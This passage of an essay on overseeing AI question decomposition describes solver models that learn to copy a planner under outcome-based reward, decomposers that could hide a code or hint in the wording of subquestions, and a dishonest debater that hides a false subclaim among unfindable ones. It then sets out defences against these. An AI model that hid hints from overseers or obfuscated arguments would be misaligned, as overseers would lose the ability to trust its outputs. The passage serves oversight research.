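Reinforcement on final results is more likely to produce copying than training by imitation is, because it rewards any subquestion that leads solvers to the right answer, just as training rewarded the tutor for giving away solutions. It can also make solvers contribute less. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which a planner and a solver take turns on mathematics problems. Both roles use the same weights, and every turn receives credit for the final result. After training, the solver often returned a blank or just summarised or copied what the planner had written.

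Zhang and colleagues measured this by blocking the model's attention to one agent's step and recording how much the next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. Afterwards the planner dominated, and accuracy on a set of 500 problems had fallen from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent. An instruction to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy only to 75.6 per cent.

Part of the cause was a formula that averaged credit over the number of turns and so favoured short exchanges. Removing it reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A revised method that also rewarded influential steps, and let the solver discard its earlier work and restart, reached 78.4 per cent. These results show that a solver can start copying without any change in how the planner writes, but they aren't evidence about isolated solvers, because this solver could see the original question.

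Imitating people who split questions neutrally creates no such incentive. Yudkowsky considered exact imitation the most interesting part of Christiano's proposal, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. But an imitation that people can't tell from the original could still differ in ways they don't notice, such as a code in the wording of subquestions. Christiano replied that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and that the approach didn't rely on it.

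Imitation also teaches a model to copy the answer into its subtasks if the training examples do so. In *D-CORE* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, the model writes subtasks from a prompt that includes the question and Y*, the usual symbol for a reference answer. It is then trained to produce the completed reasoning from a prompt that includes the question but not Y*. If the subtasks hint at the reference answer, the model learns to write hints, and on new questions it would be hinting at its own guess. The safest course is to train on examples written without access to the answer. If developers also need reinforcement learning, they can base the reward on approval given before any solver replies, as in MONA, so that the model isn't rewarded for steering solvers.

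### A design that combines the defences

An overseer can reduce both the opportunities for a decomposition to pass on a conclusion and the damage when it does. Four measures address different parts of this problem, and each has a drawback.

**Typed subquestions.** A decomposer that fills in fields instead of writing text can't hint through its wording, though its choices can still convey a few bits of information about the answer. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, finds that fixed decompositions written by people suit tasks with a known process, where they save planning and make results less variable. But they can't adapt to unusual inputs. For example, if a band recorded under another name before it officially formed, a form without a field for that would lead to the wrong date. It is also unclear how many tasks would fit into such forms. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for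 AI Safety* (2026) describes which tasks researchers can usefully decompose as an open question, and notes that subtasks can fail because they lack context.

One option is to give the recomposer the original question, the subquestions and the subanswers, but not the decomposer's reasoning or conclusion, so that it has no stated conclusion to prefer over the subanswers. This also makes planted-conclusion tests easier to interpret, because a planted conclusion can reach the final answer only through the decomposition. However, the recomposer loses useful explanations, such as why the decomposer asked about a first concert instead of a formation date. It has to judge whether the subanswers are enough, and it should be able to reply that they aren't. Withholding the notes will probably reduce accuracy somewhat, as isolating the solvers did in the 2023 experiment.

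**Routine planted-conclusion tests.** The overseer could rerun one question in 20 under each of two opposite planted conclusions. This adds about 10 per cent to the number of runs, and a little more to check that the decomposer accepted the planted conclusion. After 6,000 questions, the overseer would have 300 pairs. If no answer changes in any of them, that is enough to put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the rate at which planted conclusions change answers. The overseer has to restart the count after any model update, because the new version may behave differently, and must also keep the results out of the training reward.

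The overseer can find the important steps by giving the recomposer altered subanswers and seeing which ones change the final answer. A person or program that doesn't know the decomposer's conclusion then checks each of those steps independently by answering a neutrally worded question about it. In the example of the two bands, both dates affect the final answer, and looking them up would show that 2006 is wrong.

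Asking a second model is cheaper than consulting a source, but models tend to make the same mistakes:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one model knew the answer to 98.4 per cent.
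- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared models on rough numerical estimates. The average errors of two models on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find closer agreement between models with shared characteristics. It also found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors, so a stronger checker may be a less independent one.

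When a question contains a hidden answer, a second model can still help if it receives a neutral version, because it won't have read the hint. It helps much less when both models learned the same misconception in training. A calculation, a database or an original document is a better check where one exists.

Some decompositions have no steps that anyone can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest model can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that an honest opponent can't find the false one, even if both models know there is one. In the paper's remedy, one model, the prover, proposes subclaims and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover can win only by showing that one of these probabilities is wrong in a particular direction. The estimator can therefore defeat an argument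 without locating its flaw, by giving many of the subclaims low probabilities.

However, the method also rejects correct arguments that a small change in the probabilities would overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when people's judgements of the subclaims are imprecise anyway. An overseer of decompositions could adopt a similar rule and withhold an answer if its important steps can't be checked or if a slight change in a subanswer would reverse it. If two bands formed a year apart and the solvers' dates are often a year out, the system would have to leave open which band formed first.

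For the two-band question, the complete design roughly doubles the work. An ordinary run takes four model calls: one for the decomposer, two for the solvers and one for the recomposer. The planted tests add about half a call per question on average, the search for important steps adds two calls, and looking up both dates adds two searches. On harder questions, the checks would account for most of the work, since an expert might need a day to verify one important step. The overseer could check a random sample of those steps instead, but that would give only a statistical limit on errors in the rest.
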